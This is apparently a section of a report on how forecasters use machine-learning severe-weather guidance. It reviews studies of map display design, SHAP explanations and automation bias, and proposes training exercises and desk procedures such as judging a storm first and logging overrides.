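A change in the display can also make people quicker to see a threat without making them better at recognizing one. FLASH predicts how rare flooding will be, in years, for every square kilometer of the conterminous United States. On the national map of its early website, each pixel covered at least 112 of these grid cells and showed the color for the highest value among them. Forecasters in a 2013 testbed thought this caused more false alarms than usual.

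*Effects of Display Design on Signal Detection in Flash Flood Forecasting* (Argyle, Gourley and colleagues, 2016) compared the original map with one that averaged the cells in each pixel. If one of a pixel's 112 cells has a 200-year flood and the rest have nothing, the original map colors the pixel for 200 years and the averaged map colors it for less than two.

The participants were 30 students and postdoctoral researchers with at least a year's experience in meteorology, but little or none with FLASH. They looked at maps of 40 real floods, half of which had caused at least $500,000 in damage, and judged whether each flood had reached that amount. A "false alarm" in this experiment therefore meant overestimating the damage from a real flood.

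With the maximum, participants identified 81% of the damaging floods, compared with 57% with the average. But they also wrongly judged 50% of the lesser floods to be damaging with the maximum, compared with 25% with the average. Their ability to tell the two kinds of flood apart did not differ significantly. The maximum mainly made them more willing to say "yes", much like lowering a warning threshold.

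Argyle and colleagues recommend the maximum for flash floods because a missed flood can kill people. Whether the maximum is the better choice depends on how common damaging floods are. With a *C*/*L* of 0.25 and equal numbers of damaging and lesser floods, the maximum gives a total cost of about 104 per 100 floods, against 127 for the average. If only one flood in ten were damaging and the error rates stayed the same, the average would have the lower total cost, at 45 against 61.

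In these figures, every "yes" counts as a warning, but a forecaster would normally use a national map to decide where to zoom in. A false alarm at that stage leads only to a closer look, but if averaging hides a flood, the forecaster may never check that area. The maximum is therefore the better choice for an overview, as long as the forecaster then checks the full-resolution map. Participants did much worse on maps where the predicted flooding covered a large area, though the researchers added this comparison after seeing the first results.

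### What forecasters asked for from storm-scale ensembles

Warning forecasters have views about which displays would help. Demuth, Morss and colleagues interviewed 31 National Weather Service forecasters from 12 local offices in 2017 for *Recommendations for Developing Useful and Usable Convection-Allowing Model Ensemble Information* (2020). The interviews covered hazards within the next 24 hours and ensembles of conventional weather simulations. Only seven forecasters chose severe storms as their topic, while 14 chose winter weather and nine heavy rain.

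The researchers showed them paper mock-ups of six kinds of map. Two showed the probability of exceeding a threshold, one at each point and the other within 40 km of each point. These probabilities can differ greatly for the same forecast. Suppose 18 simulations all produce heavy rain within 40 km of a town, but each in a different place. The probability at any one of those places is 1 in 18, or about 6%, while the probability within 40 km of the town is 100%. Both are correct, but a forecaster who doesn't notice the distance in the label could think one map shows a much greater threat.

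Some of the forecasters the researchers watched at work called processed probabilities a "black box" because they couldn't easily tell which data had gone into them. Those probabilities came from conventional models, so the complaint isn't specific to machine learning.

One mock-up drew probability contours over the rainfall from a single simulation. Most forecasters liked this "combination" map, and some said it would give them more confidence in the probabilities. Others thought it contained too much information, and one suspected that forecasters would be "skewed very hard toward whatever the control member is showing".

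That suspicion has some support. In *Meteorologists’ Interpretations of Storm-Scale Ensemble-Based Forecast Guidance*, Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 62 meteorologists at a 2017 testbed and found that those who thought in terms of a single outcome tended to focus on the worst case. They also tended to change their understanding of probability when the graphics showed a different weather variable. A combination map could encourage both habits if the simulation underneath was the most severe.

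Most forecasters also liked a map of when a hazard would begin, which they thought would help with staffing, warning start times and questions from emergency managers. The mock-up showed the average start time, which can hide the range. If half the simulations start the storms at 2 p.m. and half at 6 p.m., the map shows 4 p.m., although no simulation starts them then. Forecasters asked for the earliest and latest times as well, which would show the range. Two also worried that an early round of storms would hide a later one. A map of average duration had a similar flaw. Demuth and colleagues note that the average could come from only one or a few simulations.

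Forecasters also looked at trends, and several said they became more confident when a model predicted the same thing run after run. But successive runs share many of the model's errors, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the prediction is right. The same applies to a storm probability that stays at 60% through five updates.

### Machine-learning guidance in the 2022 testbed

Paper mock-ups can show which displays forecasters like, but not whether those displays improve their forecasts. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested WoFS-ML-Severe on live weather in May and early June 2022. Participants worked online and drew maps of the probability of tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind for two one-hour periods, up to about three hours ahead.

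The organizers randomly assigned participants to two groups, each with two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, such as researchers. Both groups could use all the ordinary WoFS products, and one could also use the machine-learning guidance. Most participants attended for a week and spent time in both groups.

The forecasters with machine-learning guidance drew more accurate maps for all three hazards. They scored 20% to 25% higher for hail and wind on a measure that combines detection and false alarms over a range of probability thresholds. Their tornado score was more than 50% higher, but few tornadoes occurred during the forecast periods. Their probabilities were also better calibrated, and evaluators rated their maps significantly higher the next day.

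On 3 May, for example, the machine-learning guidance highlighted northwest Ohio, where the ordinary WoFS output showed only a weak signal for wind. The group with the guidance correctly included this area in its forecasts. On 26 May, one forecaster with the guidance drew a small area that matched the wind reports well, while forecasters without it covered about six times as much ground.

Participants with the guidance often reported viewing 11 or more WoFS products, while those without it often reported ten or fewer. Flora, Gallo and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the guidance gave a concise probability. Participants may have looked further when the guidance highlighted an unexpected area. This checking is sensible, but the extra products could explain part of the improvement in their forecasts. The two groups were about equally confident, although the group with the guidance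 made better forecasts.

Only an honor system kept the control group from opening the machine-learning maps, and any cheating would probably have reduced the difference between the groups. The larger limitation for this topic is that participants drew hourly outlooks instead of issuing warnings, so they had more time to compare products than a warning forecaster would.

The experiment supports adding the probabilities to an already crowded set of products. It didn't compare ways of drawing them, but participants' comments suggest some improvements. Some were unsure how to interpret a probability attached to a storm, some thought the outlines were too large for warning work, and others disliked the single-color scale. Participants also asked for a separate forecast of hail size or wind speed, which would make it harder to mistake probability for intensity.

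### Comparing a storm's inputs with past storms

Participants could also click on a storm and see five of the model's predictors, with a mark showing where each value fell among past storms that had produced severe weather. Forecasters can quickly spot an absurd value on such a display, but they can easily infer too much from a normal one.

Suppose the storm's wind shear (the change in wind with height) is higher than in half of past severe storms. If it is also higher than in half of the storms that weren't severe, it doesn't help the forecaster distinguish the two. If it is higher than in 90% of the non-severe storms, shear at least this high is five times as common in severe storms, which is useful evidence. The graphic would look the same in both cases. A second mark showing where the value fell among non-severe storms would let the forecaster see the difference.

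The graphic also couldn't show why a particular storm had received a high probability. For each hazard, its designers had chosen five predictors that mattered across the whole dataset. The software showed the same five for every storm, so the main reason for an unusual storm's 60% probability might not have been among them.

### How a feature attribution works

A feature attribution divides a model's output for one case among its inputs. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used method, adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

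Take an invented model with two inputs, low-level rotation and wind shear. It gives the average storm a 10% chance of a tornado and this storm 60%. SHAP needs to know what the model would predict from each input alone. It estimates this by averaging the model's output over values of the missing input from other storms:

| Inputs the model knows | Probability of a tornado |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
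| Rotation only | 30% |
| Wind shear only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

If we add rotation first, the probability rises by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. If we add it after wind shear, the probability rises by 40 points, from 20% to 60%. SHAP averages the two and credits rotation with 30 points. Wind shear gets the average of 10 and 30, or 20 points. The starting 10% plus these two credits equals the final 60%. A model such as TORP, with 62 predictors, has far too many orders to try one by one, so software uses faster calculations.

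The forecaster would see a long bar for rotation and a shorter one for wind shear. The long bar shows that the 60% depends heavily on the velocity data, so these data are worth checking first.

Now suppose the forecaster finds that hail has corrupted the velocity data. The table shows that the model gives 20% when wind shear is its only input. Subtracting the 30 points for rotation from the bar chart would leave 30%, which is too high because half of the 20 points credited to wind shear arise only in combination with strong rotation. With a 25% threshold, that error would lead the forecaster to issue a warning that the correct figure doesn't support. An ordinary bar chart doesn't show this interaction, so it would be safer for the software to recalculate the probability without the bad input.

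### Explaining the model and judging the storm

The SHAP bars explain the model's calculation. They would be identical whether the rotation was real or an artifact of hail, and if the model had learned a false relationship, they would accurately show how that relationship produced the wrong answer. Evidence about the storm has to come from observations, such as a clean velocity scan or a spotter's report.

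A forecaster who confuses the two may count the same evidence twice. If the display shows a long bar for rotation and the forecaster then finds strong rotation on the radar, this confirms that the input was real, but the model already used that rotation to calculate the 60%.

An interface that shows similar past storms may be more natural for people who reason from images. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) describes one for the Korea Meteorological Administration. A forecaster chooses a date and sees the radar data, the areas of rain the software picked out, and similar cases. The developers say it is ready to deploy on the agency's internal network.

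Past cases give the forecaster more direct evidence about the storm, provided the display also shows their outcomes. But a few examples can mislead the forecaster about how often something happens. If the software shows three similar storms that all caused floods, the forecaster may not realize that only 20 of the 100 most similar storms did. Examples can also be too persuasive. In the experiment on explanation styles described earlier, people who saw examples were worse at holding to their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

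### Whether explanations improve decisions

The 2022 testbed can't show whether its explanation graphics helped. Everyone who had the graphics also had the probabilities, so the improvement could have come entirely from the probabilities. A third group with only the probabilities would have separated the two effects.

Most participants rated the graphics at least somewhat useful, but many said they had used them little or not at all. Many said the graphics didn't change their confidence. Some felt more confident because they understood the inputs better, while others found the extra information overwhelming. Participants had little training with the graphics, so these reactions might change with practice.

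In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration reviewed three prototype interfaces and three types of explanation. They found the research promising, but said the interface would need to connect to the systems they already used. The survey covered whether the explanations seemed useful to the forecasters, so it can't show whether they would improve their decisions. Because only four forecasters took part, the results are best treated as design advice.

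Greater confidence is an improvement only if forecasters gain more of it when the guidance is right than when it is wrong. An explanation that raises confidence equally in both cases will make them more willing to act on bad guidance as well as good. None of these studies measured whether forecasters became better at telling good guidance from bad, and experiments in other fields give little reason to assume that they would. Highlighting influential words in hotel reviews, for example, did not make people significantly more accurate than people working alone.

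Gunning and colleagues (2021), whom Flora, Gallo and colleagues also cite, reviewed a large research program on explainable AI. They found that the mental effort of studying explanations can make people perform worse, and that explanations helped mainly when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. If this holds for warning forecasters, explanations would be most useful when something about the storm or the probability looks odd. Letting forecasters open them with a click would therefore be better than keeping them on the screen, but this depends on forecasters noticing that something is odd.

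### Which design choices have evidence behind them

The best-supported choice is to show forecasters an explicit probability of the event they have to decide about. Showing it improved students' wind advisories and probably contributed to the better maps in 2022. Neither experiment involved warnings, but their results were consistent across different people, hazards and guidance.

Reasonable evidence also supports making probabilities easy to read, since even students trained in meteorology disagreed about a color chart in a fifth of cases. Printing the number beside the color is an obvious remedy, and WoFS-ML-Severe already does this on some maps. For national flood maps, the evidence favors the maximum over the average if the aim is to miss as little as possible, but the maximum also produces more false alarms.

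Support for several other choices comes only from what people said they liked:

- Most of the 31 forecasters liked combination and timing maps, but they saw them on paper and made no decisions with them.
- In 2022, participants most often preferred explanations with predictors chosen for each storm over a fixed set, after seeing a single picture of both. Many had no preference, and one suggested combining the two.
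- The Korean forecasters wanted explanations inside their existing systems. This is only four people's opinion, but it is easy to believe, because a busy forecaster may never open a separate program.

Other improvements are supported only by reasoning. They include labeling each probability with its event, area and time period, avoiding the radar's colors, and showing severity separately from probability. Developers can reasonably adopt these without a large trial because they require little of the forecaster's attention and are easy to reverse.

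Explanation graphics should meet a higher standard because they take time to read during a warning decision. Before putting them on every forecaster's screen, developers should show that forecasters who use them reject more wrong guidance without rejecting more correct guidance.

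## Training and desk procedures for appropriate reliance

A display can show which input raised a probability, but forecasters need training to recognize when that input is wrong, and a routine to make sure someone checks it. The National Weather Service trains its forecasters at length in reading radar. Judging by its course outlines, it spends much less time on machine-learning guidance, and that training mostly covers what the products are and how to use them.

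### What forecasters learn now

New forecasters take the Radar and Applications Course, which the National Weather Service teaches online and then in a five-day workshop in Norman, Oklahoma. The online lessons take a little over 60 hours. About 24 cover how the radar works and how to read its products, 13 cover storm structure and 11 cover the basics of warning. Three hours cover MRMS, the system that includes ProbSevere, and one covers the human side of warning work.

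In the workshop, forecasters practice on a simulator that replays past events in the software they use on shift. They can now also run replays in the cloud from anywhere, and in some other exercises they receive a score and immediate expert feedback. According to CIWRO's *Operations Training Unit* (2026), 455 new forecasters have trained in warning operations since 2021. The unit was formed in 2026, when the Weather Service merged several training divisions.

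Forecasters can later take the human factors track of the National Weather Service's Warning Operations Course (WOC). The nine-hour track covers intuition, decision styles, teamwork and ways to find the root cause of a mistake, and includes a two-hour simulation. Most people who take the WOC are in their second or third year, so forecasters who trained long before ProbSevere version 3 depend more on refreshers and webinars. These programs are all American, and other countries may teach the subject differently.

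The courses also teach a fixed routine for warning decisions. The National Weather Service's *Convective Storm Structure and Evolution* calls it I-SPIDA ("identify, scan, prioritize, interrogate, decide, act"), which replaces the older SRAD routine. The forecaster identifies the day's hazards, scans all the storms in the area, picks the most urgent one and examines it from the lowest radar angle upward. The forecaster then decides whether to warn, acts on the decision and starts again.

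The National Weather Service's summary sheet *The I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (2026) lists radar and environmental values to look for. For example, it suggests that a tornado warning is likely needed when rotation reaches 30 knots in a favorable environment. The sheet mentions hail-size estimates from older algorithms, but its text doesn't name a machine-learning product, so it doesn't help a forecaster interpret, for instance, a 60% probability from ProbSevere.

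### Learning how a model works and learning to spot its errors

The short lessons on individual products mostly explain how the models work. Lindstrom's *LightningCast*, a 20-minute lesson, has four objectives: to know which satellite channels the model uses, interpret its percentages, understand how its developers trained it and find its output. None of the objectives is to recognize a bad forecast, though an instructor may mention weaknesses.

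Some lessons warn forecasters about the type of model. Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022) told forecasters in their talk *ProbSevere* that version 3's decision trees were easier to overfit, meaning they could learn quirks of the training storms that don't recur elsewhere. They also called the new models more of a black box. These warnings are fair, but a forecaster can't use them to decide which of tonight's storms has a misleading probability.

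CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) is more useful for this because it lists four specific limitations. Instructors could turn each one into practice:

| Limitation in the guide | What a trainee could practice |
|---|---|
| ProbSevere must first identify a storm object | Finding a growing storm that has no outline |
| Shallow and low-lightning storms often get low probabilities | Judging rotation in a shallow storm that ProbSevere puts at 5% |
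| Poor tracking in squall lines can distort trends | Checking whether a sudden drop follows a merger or split |
| The radar inputs are coarser than the radar's full-resolution data | Looking for small, tight rotation in the base data |

Knowing how a model works can help forecasters if it lets them predict its errors. Slides from a short course by CIRA (2024), a research institute at Colorado State University, show that lightning and radar inputs contributed most to ProbSevere's probability for one storm. A forecaster who knows this could infer that ProbSevere might give too low a probability to a dangerous storm with little lightning. Most forecasters probably need to see this happen a few times to remember it on a busy shift.

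### Experiments that let people see automation fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experience with failures makes people more careful in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced cases in which the aid missed a fault. The researchers told the others only that failures could occur.

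Participants who had experienced the misses later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other participants and made just as many commission errors. If forecasters respond the same way, practice with storms that ProbSevere failed to flag won't teach them to question a misleading 75% probability, so they would also need practice with false alarms.

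Trainees who see mostly failures could also start dismissing good guidance, as many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did after watching a model make mistakes. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures had stronger effects than correct advice did.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. This is consistent with the result for omission errors, because training can make an error less common without eliminating it. An office that has trained its forecasters would still need someone to check for mistakes.

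### Asking for a judgment before showing the advice

A procedure used at the moment of decision might work better than a lesson taught months earlier. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such procedures with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases.

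Researchers tested three designs for presenting an AI's advice. In the first, people decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. In the second, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary ones that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Three designs that prompt thinking |
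|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them were still much less accurate than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, so the averages imply that people's accuracy on the other cases fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues did not report these rough estimates, but the drop suggests that the designs also made people reject some good advice.

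If the same rates applied to an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, the three designs would gain about 2 percentage points of accuracy from the cases it got wrong and lose between 4 and 5 from the cases it got right. A procedure that helps forecasters use a mediocre product might therefore make their decisions worse when the product is more accurate.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The paper also gives no decision times. People found the three designs more complex than the ordinary ones, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked least. Forecasters might similarly resist a procedure that helps them.

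### What feedback can teach

None of the experiments described here gave warning forecasters feedback on their calibration. Short's students saw the snowfall after every decision and still overestimated the better service's error rate, which suggests that seeing outcomes one at a time isn't enough to correct such estimates. Snellman's weekly comparisons of rain forecasts with the guidance are more encouraging, though not conclusive.

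A short course can't provide enough cases for trainees to learn much about their own calibration. That takes a record covering several seasons, or results pooled with colleagues. A short exercise is better for teaching trainees to recognize particular errors.

### A replay exercise with twelve storms

In the following exercise, forecasters practice on ProbSevere's failures and judge each storm before they see the model's probability of a tornado in the next hour. Each storm takes about seven minutes.

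1. With the guidance hidden, the trainee studies the radar, satellite images and environment for three minutes. They record a probability of a tornado and whether they would warn.
2. The software shows the guidance.
3. The trainee has one minute to record a revised probability, a final decision and a short reason.
4. The instructor reveals what happened.
5. For three minutes, they review the trainee's first error and the guidance's error separately. They discuss what evidence each one missed and whether anyone could have recognized the problem beforehand.

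Twelve storms would take 84 minutes and fit within a two-hour simulation like the one in the human factors track. In four storms, the guidance is right and most forecasters' first impression is wrong. In another four, the guidance fails for a reason that is visible on the screen. Two are straightforward, and both the guidance and the first impression are right. In the last two, the guidance gives a well-founded 60% chance of a tornado but none forms, so that trainees learn not to treat every bad outcome as a bad forecast.

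Instructors should choose which nowcast failures to show trainees by what caused them. Trainees can learn to spot a hail-corrupted velocity scan that produces a 70% tornado probability. There may be nothing to learn from a storm that has clean data and strong rotation but doesn't produce a tornado.

Here are one trainee's invented results for six of the storms:

| Storm | Radar only | Guidance | Revised | Tornado? |
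|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Alarming rotation, unfavorable environment | 50% | 10% | 20% | No |
| B. Unremarkable part of a squall line | 10% | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| C. Shallow storm with little lightning | 40% | 5% | 30% | Yes |
| D. Velocity data corrupted by hail | 15% | 70% | 50% | No |
| E. Strong, persistent rotation | 70% | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| F. Weak, disorganized storm | 5% | 5% | 5% | No |
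| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.197 | |

The trainee's revised probabilities scored better than either the initial probabilities or the guidance. With the 25% threshold used earlier, the trainee made five correct warning decisions out of six, compared with four each for radar alone and the guidance. The trainee changed to the correct decision on A and B and kept a correct decision on C, but abandoned a correct decision on D and issued a false alarm.

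The instructor can learn more from the size of each revision than from the final decisions. On the two storms where the guidance was better, the trainee moved 75% and 60% of the way toward it. On storms C and D, where the guidance was worse, they moved 29% and 64% of the way. The trainee seems to recognize a shallow storm that ProbSevere underrates, but doesn't seem to check the velocity data when ProbSevere gives a high probability. The instructor could assign more cases like D, although a single mistake might have been a lapse.

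The guidance fails far more often in this exercise than it should at work. Instructors would need to tell trainees this, and could end the course with a random sample of ordinary storms so that nobody leaves expecting ProbSevere to be wrong a third of the time. They should also run the current version of the model on the archived data so that trainees don't practice on an outdated product. The storms should not come from the model's training set, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

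A flash-flood version of the exercise could hide the model's rainfall forecast at first and include a rain gauge that disagrees with the radar. This would test whether the trainee notices that the radar data, which both they and the model rely on, is wrong.

### Whether the training would work on shift

The exercise needs testing with forecasters before anyone relies on it, because Bahner and colleagues studied a process-control task and Buçinca and colleagues studied decisions about meals. Forecasters who do well in the exercise may still do worse on shift. In the exercise they have only one storm to consider and know that some of the guidance is wrong, but on shift they may have a dozen storms and no reason to expect a failure.

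A good test would randomly assign some forecasters to the exercise and others to an equally long lesson on how ProbSevere works. Three months later, both groups would issue warnings during a replay of a busy weather event that included a few guidance errors. Researchers would compare how often each group followed wrong guidance, how often it rejected correct guidance, and how early it issued warnings. If the groups did equally well, the Weather Service could use the simpler lesson.

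### When to open the guidance

ProbSevere helps forecasters decide which storm to examine, so they need to see it early, even though an early number could anchor their reading of the radar. According to CIMSS, ProbSevere appears in the Weather Service's display software as an inner outline colored by the chance of any severe weather and an outer one colored by the chance of a tornado. Forecasters see the exact values when they hover over the storm.

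An office could therefore leave the outlines on during the scan and turn them off when a forecaster begins examining a storm. After checking the radar, the forecaster would note a rough probability, such as "about 30%", and then open the guidance. The guidance would still have some early influence, because the forecaster would have seen the storm's color during the scan. Using a single color for every storm above a low threshold would reveal less about the guidance at that stage.

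Noting a judgment before opening the guidance is most worthwhile for ambiguous storms, where the guidance is most likely to change the decision. If the radar already shows clear evidence of a tornado, forecasters should warn without opening the guidance. If there are too many storms to examine, they may have to rely on the guidance and accept a higher risk of error.

### Who checks the storms without alerts

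The I-SPIDA lesson tells forecasters to scan both warned and unwarned storms. In its practice case, one storm is probably producing a tornado but already has a warning with about 25 minutes left. The lesson gives priority to a second storm, which is strengthening and has no warning, and still recommends a glance at a third, weak storm.

When the guidance shows nothing, a busy forecaster may skip checking for storms it has missed. An office could make one person responsible for this check. Every ten minutes, that person would turn off the guidance and spend 30 seconds looking for new, shallow or strengthening storms, which would take about 5% of their time. The mesoanalyst, who tracks the environment around the storms, would be a good choice because they already know where new storms are likely to form. The lesson mentions that offices can also receive mesoanalysis remotely, which could help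 a short-staffed office.

### How to log overrides

A decision not to warn usually leaves no product showing that the forecaster considered the storm. The I-SPIDA lesson treats not warning as a valid decision as long as it is deliberate. An office that wants to learn from these decisions needs to record them.

When a forecaster overrides the guidance, the software could automatically save the time, the storm, the guidance's probability and the model version. The forecaster would add their own probability and choose a reason from a short list, such as "bad velocity data", "spotter report" or "environment". A log of overrides alone would not show over-reliance, so the software should also ask for a reason in a small random sample of cases where the forecaster followed the guidance.

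Forecasters already have some practice in giving reasons. In the National Weather Service's 2019 Severe Forecast Challenge, they forecast severe weather at a specific point and explained why they expected it. A desk log could let them mark a decision with one click during an outbreak and fill in the reason afterward. By then they may know what happened, so the log should show which reasons they added later.

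Offices could discuss the logs in after-action reviews, which the human factors track already teaches, and share recurring failures in the National Weather Service's Storm of the Month webinars, which are meant for such lessons. They should keep the logs out of performance reviews, because using them there could recreate the pressure to follow guidance that Snellman described.

### Practice without the guidance

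Forecasters may also lose some of their skill at working without guidance, though the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports problems when people returned to manual work after using the most automated of several aids. ProbSevere leaves the warning decision to the forecaster, so its effect on skill might be smaller.

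The simulator is the right place to practice without learned guidance, because hiding useful guidance during a real storm could leave someone without a warning. Each forecaster could work through one such replay before the severe weather season. If offices used replays of similar difficulty every year, they could also see whether unaided performance was declining. They would have to pool results across forecasters, because one replay would reveal little about an individual. Nobody knows how often forecasters need this practice, and once a year is only a convenient starting point.

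### Whether the extra steps would delay warnings

Forecasters could reasonably object that they have no time for these procedures. The National Weather Service's *I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (2023) allows less than 30 seconds to scan the storms, less than 15 seconds to pick one, three to four minutes to examine it and less than 15 seconds to decide. Adding Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait would at least triple the time for the decision without showing the forecaster anything new.

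Noting a probability, opening the guidance and choosing a reason might take 20 seconds. A storm moving at 50 knots covers about 500 meters in that time. On 3 May 1999, when the Norman office issued a warning product about every four minutes, these steps would have taken five minutes of every hour, or about 8% of one forecaster's time. Every storm waiting for attention would have waited a little longer. The delay could be much longer if the forecaster became unsure and waited for another radar scan.

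Offices can limit the delay by asking for the extra steps only with ambiguous storms. They could also let forecasters warn as soon as their own probability passes the threshold and open the guidance afterward. The guidance could still prompt a warning that the forecaster would have missed, without delaying those the forecaster was already prepared to issue. It would come too late to prevent some false alarms, but that may be acceptable with the *C*/*L* of 0.25 used earlier.

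The extra steps might also save time when the guidance lets forecasters warn without waiting for another scan, as some reported in the 2021 TORP evaluation. A testbed could measure whether the time saved outweighs the delays by comparing warning times and errors with and without the steps in the same replayed storms. If warnings came later and forecasters made just as many mistakes, the office should drop the steps.
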